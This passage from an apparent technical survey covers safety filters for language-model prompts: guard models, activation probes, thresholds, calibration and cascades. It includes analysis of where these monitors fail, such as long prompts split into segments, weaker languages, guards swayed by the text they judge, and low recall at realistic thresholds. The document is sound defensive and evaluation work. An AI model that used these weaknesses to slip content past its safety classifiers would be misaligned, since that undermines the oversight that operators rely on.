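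The words that distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary prompts were mostly about AI companies and their rules. "ChatGPT" was the most frequent keyword in jailbreaks but also appeared in ordinary prompts, whereas "OpenAI" and words about ethics were more characteristic of jailbreaks. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that references to a model's developers and their rules could serve as a warning sign. Such references are absent from prompt (a) but present in a student's question about OpenAI's ethics guidelines. A separate program produced the keywords, so they describe the collection and do not explain the fine-tuned BERT's decisions.

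### Guard models

*Defensive M2S* (2026) describes language-model guards as the dominant design for safety classification. Such a guard receives the prompt with instructions that describe the policy and the verdict's format. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, Llama Guard 4 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories that the text violates. Prompt (a) would presumably fall under non-violent crimes, which include vandalism and hacking.

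If c stands for the instructions, the probabilities that the guard model assigns to the two possible verdicts give a score:

s(x) = P(unsafe | c, x) / (P(unsafe | c, x) + P(safe | c, x))

*Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) used the probability of "Yes" as its score. The score correlated well with the average rating from human raters, and the paper suggested sending only the uncertain cases to people.

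A model may split the probability of an answer among variants of the same word, such as "Yes" and "yes". IBM's guard, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), answers "Yes" for unsafe and "No" for safe, and adds up the probabilities of each answer's variants among the most probable tokens. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.55, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.25. Counting only "Yes" and "No", the score is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.25), or 0.69. Including "yes" raises it to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.25), or 0.74.

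Training makes the correct verdict more probable, token by token. If the verdict consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the loss is:

L(x) = −Σ ln p(yⱼ | c, x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

For a one-word verdict with only two possible words, this is the same cross-entropy loss as for an encoder.

Other guards obtain a score differently. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes one that writes a risk score as a number, along with the category. LLaDA-Guard, the guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, reverses the question and compares how well each label explains the prompt:

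score(x) = ln p(x | unsafe) − ln p(x | safe)

The classifier estimates a probability for each label by hiding parts of the prompt and measuring how well it restores them under that label. Naive Bayes compares the same two probabilities, but indicator by indicator. A positive score means the prompt is classified as "unsafe".

Two labels are a poor fit for prompts on which reasonable policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team with a third label, "controversial". To find such prompts, the team trained one model on a larger share of safe examples and another on a larger share of unsafe ones. It then applied both to data they hadn't seen and used the new label where their verdicts conflicted. In strict mode, the operator treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. These are F1 scores out of 100 for prompts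 in English:

| | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 51.3 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 75.9 |

Qwen3Guard-8B's reported average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen's. The 90.0 is still useful to an operator who knows which mode suits its policy, because the large score gaps between the modes come mainly from differences in the test sets' policies.

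The Llama Guards' low scores call for the same caution. Meta publishes no comparison with competing guards because the guards follow different policies. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* reports that further training on its own labels raised Llama Guard 2's F1 from 65.5 to 90.6, so an unadapted guard's score can greatly understate how well the model could perform after further training.

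A guard model doesn't have to write its verdict. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard attaches a final layer to the vector of the prompt's last token, much as an encoder does:

s(x) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(V · h))

V and W are tables of learned weights, and LayerNorm rescales the vector. The result is a probability for each of the three labels. A second output, trained only on unsafe and controversial prompts, predicts the category of harm. Depending on the model size, this version's average F1 on prompts was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than that of the version that writes its verdict.

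A guard model is itself an LLM, so the text it judges can sway its verdict, as Meta acknowledges.

### Activation probes

A model's activations are the numbers it computes in its layers as it reads a text. An activation probe applies logistic regression to them:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · hₗ(x) + b)))

Here hₗ(x) is the vector in layer l of the protected model, usually at the prompt's last token. Training adjusts only w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss.

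The protected model has to process the prompt, at least up to the layer the probe uses, before the probe can score it. The probe can therefore block a response before its first word, but only after some computation. If the prompt passes, that computation isn't wasted, because the model needs the same activations to answer. A probe on an early layer saves the most computation on flagged prompts, provided that layer already contains the information needed to classify them.

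Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried a probe at every fifth layer of Llama 2's 32 layers. They chose layer 20 because it was the lowest at which the probe recognised clearly more than 60% of ordinary questions as safe. The probe flagged 67% of a set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, close to Llama Guard 2's 70%. However, it also flagged a fifth of the ordinary questions, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none. Some of the requests counted as harmful were ambiguous, such as those for fiction about a crime, so a good filter would not necessarily flag them all.

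In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a sequel to their earlier paper, Sharma and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. Their probe scores each token as the model produces it, whereas the training label covers the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary cross-entropy would push up the scores of its innocent opening too. They therefore averaged the probe's sum z over 16 tokens at a time and gave more weight to positions with a high average:

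L = Σ vₜ × Lₜ, where vₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σ e^(z̄ₖ)

Here z̄ₜ is the average at token t, and Lₜ is the cross-entropy loss at that token. If the averages at three positions are −2, 0 and 2, the weights are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, so the harmless opening adds little to the total loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises even one confident false positive.

On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system, this probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

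### Do models represent the safety of their inputs?

A probe can work only if the activations contain information about whether a prompt is undesirable. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B, the model that recognised unsafe prompts more reliably than it refused them. They trained two kinds of classifier on activations from its last layer. A small neural network received only the vector of the last token, a marker that closes the user's instruction. A two-layer transformer, built like the LLM's own layers, received the vectors of all the tokens. The researchers also tried putting an instruction to judge safety before the prompt.

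| Classifier | Unsafe prompts flagged | Exam questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56% | 1% |
| Mistral, asked for a verdict | 84% | 2% |
| Network on the last token | 87% | 1% |
| The same, with the safety instruction | 88% | 1% |
| Transformer on all tokens | 95% | 15% |
| The same, with the safety instruction | 96% | 15% |

The last token's vector was enough to separate most of the unsafe prompts from the exam questions. The transformer caught more unsafe prompts, but it also flagged 15% of the exam questions, probably because it had fitted the training collection too closely. The safety instruction made almost no difference, so Mistral apparently computes the relevant information without the instruction.

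Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer and found that accuracy was already high from about layer 15, roughly halfway through the model. A filter could stop the computation there. Stickland and colleagues chose layer 20, but the difference may be due to the tests as much as the models. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from the collection they had trained on, while Stickland and colleagues chose their layer using questions from a different source.

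The results show that a classifier can make good predictions from the activations, but part of the signal it uses may be the style of a jailbreak rather than whether the prompt is safe. The unsafe test prompts came from the same jailbreak-heavy collection as the training prompts, while the harmless ones were exam questions, which look very different. The comparison also favours the new classifiers over Llama Guard, which was not trained on this collection.

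### Size, delay, memory and updates

Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 date from 2025, but Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still listed both in August 2026, and its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the latest safeguard model. *UniGuard* (October 2026) uses Qwen3Guard and the older Llama Guard 3 as its general-purpose comparisons. Newer guards include *HaloGuard 1.0* and YuFeng-XGuard, which comes in sizes of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

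At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone take up this much memory:

| Filter | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer of 4,096 activations | 4,097 | 8 kilobytes |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | about 0.3 billion | 0.6 gigabytes |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.2, 8 or 16 gigabytes |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 24 gigabytes |

The "86M" in Prompt Guard's name stands for 86 million parameters, which excludes the table of starting vectors for its large multilingual vocabulary. Llama Guard 4 fits on a single GPU, but in Stickland and colleagues' set-up, a separate guard roughly doubled the number of parameters held in memory. The percentage increase is smaller when the protected model is large.

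Prompt Guard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and its smaller version takes 19.3. Zaratiana and colleagues measured 426 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard-8B in a different test, so the exact ratio between these times means little. Still, a guard does far more computation. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations needs about 377,000 operations per token. A guard with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

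Small classifiers are also easier to update. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on an application's own prompts. A probe has so few weights that retraining it is quick, but it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. An operator who switches models must train a new probe, and one who uses a model through a provider's API usually has no access to its activations.

An operator can add a new category to some guards by changing their instructions. *TRACE* (2026) lists YuFeng-XGuard among the guards that support custom categories and Llama Guard 4 among those that don't. If a guard doesn't support them, the operator has to retrain it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* warns that retraining is expensive and can make a guard worse at its older categories. It proposes a separate expert model for each new threat, with a router that sends each prompt to the right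 one.

Classifiers may need frequent updates. The security company Sangfor deployed a guard with 1.7 billion parameters on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 examples. Between April and June, monitoring found threats that the guard missed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six further versions, trained in turn on three new jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content that the guard had not covered.

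### What these models gain and lose compared with indicators

All three designs take word order into account, so a trained classifier can learn who deletes what without a separate parser. It can also recognise paraphrases, because language models learn in training that "erase" and "wipe" occur in much the same places as "delete". A classifier built on such a model can often apply what it learned about one verb to the others, whereas a word-weight filter needs each verb in its training data. Neither ability guarantees the right verdict on (b), because the training labels still determine which differences matter.

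Guard models can also use context. Qwen3Guard's instructions include the preceding conversation, which would help it judge a message such as "Yes, that is the one".

The drawback is that the operator can't read the reasons for a score. A probe has a weight for each activation, but the activations have no names. A guard's category code doesn't show which words were responsible, and neither do GLiGuard's labels. *TRACE* reports that YuFeng-XGuard and Octopus, both from 2026, also write an explanation. This can help a reviewer, but the explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. A more direct check is to change one detail and score the prompt again. If replacing "my neighbour's laptop" with "my laptop" barely lowers the score of (a), the classifier is reacting to something other than whose laptop it is.

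### Long prompts and weaker languages

Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time. If the software simply cuts off the rest, an undesirable request at the end of a long document never reaches the classifier. Meta recommends splitting long prompts and checking the segments in parallel. The filter can then use the highest score:

s(x) = max(s(x₁), …, s(xₖ))

Scoring a long prompt in segments gives acceptable prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If each segment has a 1% chance, independently of the others, a harmless document of ten segments has a 9.6% chance of causing at least one. A split can also separate a request from the sentence that makes it undesirable. The undated model card for *prompt guard 68m*, a small classifier, describes overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. If the windows overlapped by 256 tokens, any passage up to that length would appear whole in at least one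 window. Overlap doesn't help if the request and the other sentence are several pages apart.

Performance also depends on the language. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 has no multilingual base model, and its AUC falls from 0.995 in English to 0.942 on the multilingual test, while the larger version stays at 0.995. For guard models, the Qwen team reports these F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode:

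| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 90.2 | 85.2 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |

WildGuard is the best of the three in English, but its F1 in Arabic is 17.3, so it must miss most toxic prompts there or flag many harmless ones. The smaller Qwen3Guard's performance drops more outside English than the larger one's, so choosing it to save memory may mean worse filtering for users who write in less common languages.

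The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. Indonesian makes up 5.4% of Qwen3Guard's training data and French only 3.0%, yet the 8B model scores 90.8 in French. PolyGuard-Qwen also drops to 74.6 in Indonesian, so the Indonesian part of the test may be harder or have less consistent labels.

Llama Guard 4 flags less in other languages than in English. In Meta's own test on model responses, its recall was 69% in English and averaged 43% in seven other languages, while its false positive rate fell from 11% to 3%. A lower threshold for those languages might catch some of the harmful responses it misses. HaloGuard flags too many harmless prompts in some languages and would need a higher threshold for them.

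## Setting the threshold when undesirable prompts are rare

Lowering the threshold can only add to the prompts a filter flags, so recall and the false positive rate both rise or stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect. The operator has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept to catch one more undesirable prompt.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report both sides of this trade for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. False positives on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, and missed attacks had a weight of 1 at first and 5 later:

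| Weight of missed attacks | Attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.7% |

The heavier weight halved the misses and more than tripled the false alarms. Part of the change may come from the probe itself, because the weights also determined which of 100 training runs the researchers kept.

### What each mistake costs

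Suppose that p is the true probability that a prompt is undesirable, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let c_FP be the cost of blocking an acceptable prompt and c_FN the cost of passing an undesirable one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and passing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The filter should therefore block when:

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

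t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also allows for costs of correct decisions. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If passing an undesirable prompt is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 0.01, and the filter blocks many prompts that are probably harmless. Elkan considers this rational and compares it to a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

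Few operators can put a number on these costs, but any weighting of error rates implies one. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the expected cost per incoming prompt is:

π × c_FN × (1 − R) + (1 − π) × c_FP × F

The weight of each error rate is the severity of the mistake multiplied by the share of prompts on which it can happen. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, Kramár and colleagues' final weights would imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and their earlier weights would imply that it is 200 times as bad.

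The formula for t also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Empirical Thresholding* recommend measuring the total cost at many thresholds on held-out data and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. In their example about credit decisions, the formula gives 0.75, but the threshold with the lowest measured cost is quite different.

### Why most flagged prompts are harmless

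Out of N prompts, Nπ are undesirable and the filter flags NπR of them. It also flags N(1 − π)F of the acceptable ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Take a service that receives one million prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 100, are undesirable. With a recall of 90%, the filter catches 90 of them:

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
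|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 15.3% |

Even in the last row, more than five of every six flagged prompts are harmless. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

The table holds recall at 90% to isolate the effect of false positives. In practice, a stricter threshold also lowers recall. If recall fell to 60% at a false positive rate of 0.05%, precision would be 10.7% instead of 15.3%, and the filter would miss 40 undesirable prompts a day instead of 10.

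The same problem affects systems that look for intruders in a network. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits these systems. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that a prompt injection detector they had trained would have a precision of 89% if 10% of inputs were injections, 43% if 1% were, and 7% if 0.1% were. Extending their calculation to 0.01% gives a precision of about 0.7%.

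The filter in *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which scores whole conversations with hand-written patterns, comes close to the first row of the table. It caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%), for a precision of 82% in this test. Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *Peak + Accumulation* describes the patterns as specific enough for production. At the same false-positive rate, a service with a million conversations a day would get about 12,000 false alarms, which might be tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check but would hardly be tolerable if it triggers a refusal.

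### What F1 and AUC leave out

Many benchmarks contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, and this hides the differences between the three rows. Here is the F1 of the same three filters on a benchmark with equal numbers of each and on the million daily prompts:

| False positive rate | F1, half harmful | F1, 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.942 | 0.018 |
| 0.1% | 0.947 | 0.151 |
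| 0.05% | 0.947 | 0.261 |

Cutting the false positive rate to a twentieth raises F1 by only 0.005 on the balanced benchmark. Most benchmarks are also too small to measure such low rates. If a filter flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and an operator can usually accept only a tiny part of that range. A filter that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.99, but it would catch no undesirable prompts for an operator who can accept a rate of only 0.1%.

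*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal computations, on four LLMs and twelve families of jailbreaks. The average AUC reached 0.962, but with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of the attacks on average across the families.

One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 2, it had an AUC of 0.942 for a family of attacks with computer-generated suffixes. It caught 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the first threshold. A filter that computed perplexity over short stretches of text caught all of these attacks on three of the four models, even with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

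### Difficult harmless prompts and ordinary traffic

Prompts (b) and (c) are useful tests because they resemble (a), but a filter that flags both does not have a false positive rate of 100% in live use. Its real rate depends on how often such prompts arrive. If h is the share of acceptable traffic that resembles the difficult test prompts, then:

F = h × F_difficult + (1 − h) × F_other

Kramár and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions that experts had selected for their resemblance to attacks. If 1% of a service's acceptable prompts were like these questions, the classifier would flag about 0.4% of all acceptable prompts; if 10% were, it would flag 1.7%. A service cannot estimate this share, h, from a benchmark of difficult prompts, and it will be much higher for a security company than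 for a recipe website.

Shire and Kim found an even larger gap. Their best detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in its ordinary test data, 31% of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections, and 48% of those written to be difficult. They warn against reading the last two figures as forecasts, but an operator can use them to see which kinds of legitimate prompt the filter often wrongly flags. Raising the threshold may not help, because about a third of all the difficult prompts scored 0.9 or higher in one training run.

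Setting a threshold on unusually easy prompts can cause the opposite error, where the filter flags more real prompts than intended. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from dolly-15k, a collection written by a company's employees. On real user prompts from ToxicChat, MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the LLM. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a threshold that flagged 8.7% of artificial harmless conversations flagged 90.9% of real ones from WildChat.

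### Setting the threshold on ordinary conversations

An operator can avoid both distortions by setting the threshold on a sample that resembles its own traffic. The filter scores every conversation in the sample, and the operator picks the threshold that only the desired share exceeds:

t = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores

Here α is the share to flag. With 10,000 conversations and an α of 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the ten highest scores.

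Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic used this target in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how many attacks got through. The comparison is fair because no classifier can look better simply by flagging more. The target was a reasonable guide to live use, where their systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of traffic.

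The 0.1% covers every flagged conversation, including any that are truly undesirable. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations is undesirable, this matters little, because at least 900 of the 1,000 flags in a million conversations would still be false alarms. It matters more for a broad policy that many of the sampled conversations break.

The sample also has to be large. If the threshold lies just below the ten highest of 10,000 scores, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a formal guarantee for a sample of m safe prompts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true rate exceeds the target by no more than:

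√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For 10,000 prompts and a δ of 5%, the bound is 1.4 percentage points. It holds for any distribution of scores, but it is far too loose for a target of 0.1%.

The sample used to set the threshold should also be separate from the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% thresholds on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance.

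If a filter scores long texts in segments, the target false positive rate has to apply to the whole text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a false positive rate of 1% per segment becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 overlapping segments. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, the rate per segment could be at most about 0.0025%. Both figures assume that the segments are independent, which overlapping segments are not, so it is safer to measure the rate by scoring whole documents from real traffic.

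Filters often look weaker with a realistic threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a threshold set on dolly-15k with one set on ToxicChat, MTK's false positive rate on Llama 2 fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, but its average detection rate also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90%?

A filter is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the prompts with a score of 0.9 are undesirable. Researchers usually test the confidence of the verdict instead, which is the score itself for "undesirable" and one minus the score for "acceptable". They group the verdicts by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented test with 1,000 prompts:

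| Average confidence | Prompts | Correct verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 200 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 700 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of prompts in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

In the example, the ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.5 points, and the filter is overconfident in every group. A low ECE does not make a filter useful. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is undesirable, a filter that gives every prompt a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but catches no undesirable prompts.

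*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. For the six that classify prompts, the average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

On jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of that ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were correct. If both figures refer to the same prompts and labels, WildGuard must also have been underconfident in many correct verdicts.

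Liu and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining the guards. Temperature scaling divides z, the difference between the outputs for the two labels, by a constant T:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With a T of 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875, while 0.5 stays the same. The researchers chose T on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks, which lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts only to 26.3%.

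Contextual calibration needs no labelled prompts. It runs the guard on a blank prompt, then divides each label's probability for a real prompt by its probability for the blank one. This lowered Llama Guard's average ECE to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method divides the probability of "unsafe" by 0.005 and pushes most prompts towards that label. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, but rose to 58.7% on the more mixed OpenAI Moderation set.

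Newer measurements of expected calibration error (ECE) vary widely. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), two methods of making guards more consistent across rewordings left Llama Guard 3 with an ECE of 23% to 29% on a test of model responses. A third method reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards in that comparison, but their confidence was less reliable.

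*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Of the reasoning guard's scores, 99.8% were practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room for adjustment. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

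Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so a threshold set as a quantile flags the same prompts before and after scaling. Shire and Kim halved their detectors' ECE this way without changing the false positive rate on difficult prompts. Calibration matters when an operator uses the cost formula or reads the score as a probability.

For either purpose, the scores also have to fit the base rate. Elkan shows how to convert a probability that is correct at one base rate, b, to another, b′. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), the rule is:

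new odds = old odds × (b′ / (1 − b′)) / (b / (1 − b))

Suppose a filter is calibrated on data in which half of the prompts are undesirable, and it gives a prompt a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 live prompts is undesirable, the odds fall to 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should block prompts whose probability of being undesirable is at least 1%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.99 on the filter's original scale. This conversion assumes that the undesirable and acceptable prompts in live traffic resemble those in the calibration data and differ only in their proportions.

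## Screening in stages and acting on a flagged prompt

A guard model that reads every prompt does most of its work on prompts that a far smaller filter could have cleared. A cascade avoids much of this work. A cheap filter reads every prompt, and a costlier one reads only the prompts that the cheap one flags. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the two stages, and t₁ and t₂ their thresholds, then:

flag x, if s₁(x) ≥ t₁ and s₂(x) ≥ t₂

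pass x, otherwise

For the example policy, the first stage could be a word filter that flags any form of "delete", including those in (a), (b) and (c). A good guard model would then flag only (a). Questions about recipes or grammar would never reach the guard model.

### What two stages cost

Let c₁ and c₂ be the cost per prompt of each stage, and q the share of prompts that the first stage passes on. Then:

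average cost = c₁ + q × c₂

In the cascade Cunningham and colleagues built for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the second stage used about three times as much compute as the first and received about 10% of traffic. With c₁ set to 1, the average compute is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. The first stage accounts for 1/1.3 of this, or 77%, which matches the share they report. Running the second stage on all traffic would use 3.

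The first stage uses most of the compute, so making it more efficient helps most. Halving c₂ lowers the total from 1.3 to 1.15, but halving c₁ lowers it to 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with an activation probe, which uses almost no compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the total fell to roughly 0.055 × 3 = 0.165. That is about an eighth of 1.3, consistent with the eightfold reduction they report.

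With these costs, a cascade is more expensive than running the second stage alone on every prompt if the first stage flags and passes on more than two thirds of them.

The same formula gives the average delay. GLiGuard takes 26 milliseconds for a short prompt and Qwen3Guard-8B takes 426. If GLiGuard sent 10% of prompts on to Qwen3Guard-8B, the average delay would be about 69 milliseconds. The flagged prompts would take 452 milliseconds, slightly longer than with Qwen3Guard-8B alone.

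### What the first stage misses

The second stage can overrule a flag, but it cannot recover a miss, because it never reads the prompt. The recall of the whole cascade is therefore:

recall = R₁ × R₂

Here R₁ is the recall of the first stage, and R₂ is the share of the undesirable prompts reaching the second stage that it flags. If R₁ is 95% and R₂ is 90%, the cascade catches 85.5% of undesirable prompts. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 95%, because it never receives the prompts that the first stage misses. For example, if someone asks for a script that "wipes" the neighbour's laptop, the word filter finds no form of "delete" and lets the prompt through, although the guard model would probably have recognised the request as undesirable.

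The first threshold should be low because a false alarm there leads to one more check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections, and kept the 0.1% target on WildChat for the second.

The false positive rates multiply as well. If the first stage flags 10% of acceptable prompts and the second flags 0.5% of those, the cascade flags 0.05% of acceptable prompts. But an operator has to measure the second stage's rate on acceptable prompts that the first stage flagged. These look suspicious, so the second stage will usually make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic.

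The first stage can check a prompt's topic without looking for harm. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's filter for biology begins with a fast classifier that only determines whether the content is related to biology. Such a classifier is probably easier to train than one that has to recognise bad intentions. How much work it saves the second stage depends on the traffic, since nearly every prompt on a medical service would be passed on.

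The simple cascade also throws away the first score once it has served its purpose. Anthropic's production system keeps it. For exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines the outputs of the probe and the second classifier before converting them into a score:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −2, z is −0.35 and the score is 0.41. If the classifier gives 3 instead, z is 1.9 and the score is 0.87. The combination did better in tests than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues say this is because the probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two ordinary classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. They chose the weights for these tests on the test data, which favours the combination a little, but equal weights worked almost as well.

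### From the 2025 classifiers to the 2026 system

In the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers system, one classifier read every prompt and another read every response as the model wrote it, with no cascade. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, this design raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

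The 2026 production system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month. This was a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without affecting the responses. Setting 0.05% against 0.38% makes the new design look better than it is, because the policies, thresholds and underlying models had changed too. The 2026 paper includes a version of the older design that refused only 0.073%:

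| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The production system's clearest advantage is that it needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. If the older design added 23.7% to computation in this comparison too, the production system would add less than 1%. It refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe.

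Screening in stages accounts for only part of the reduction in compute. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the newer, better optimised second-stage classifier would have used three times less on its own.

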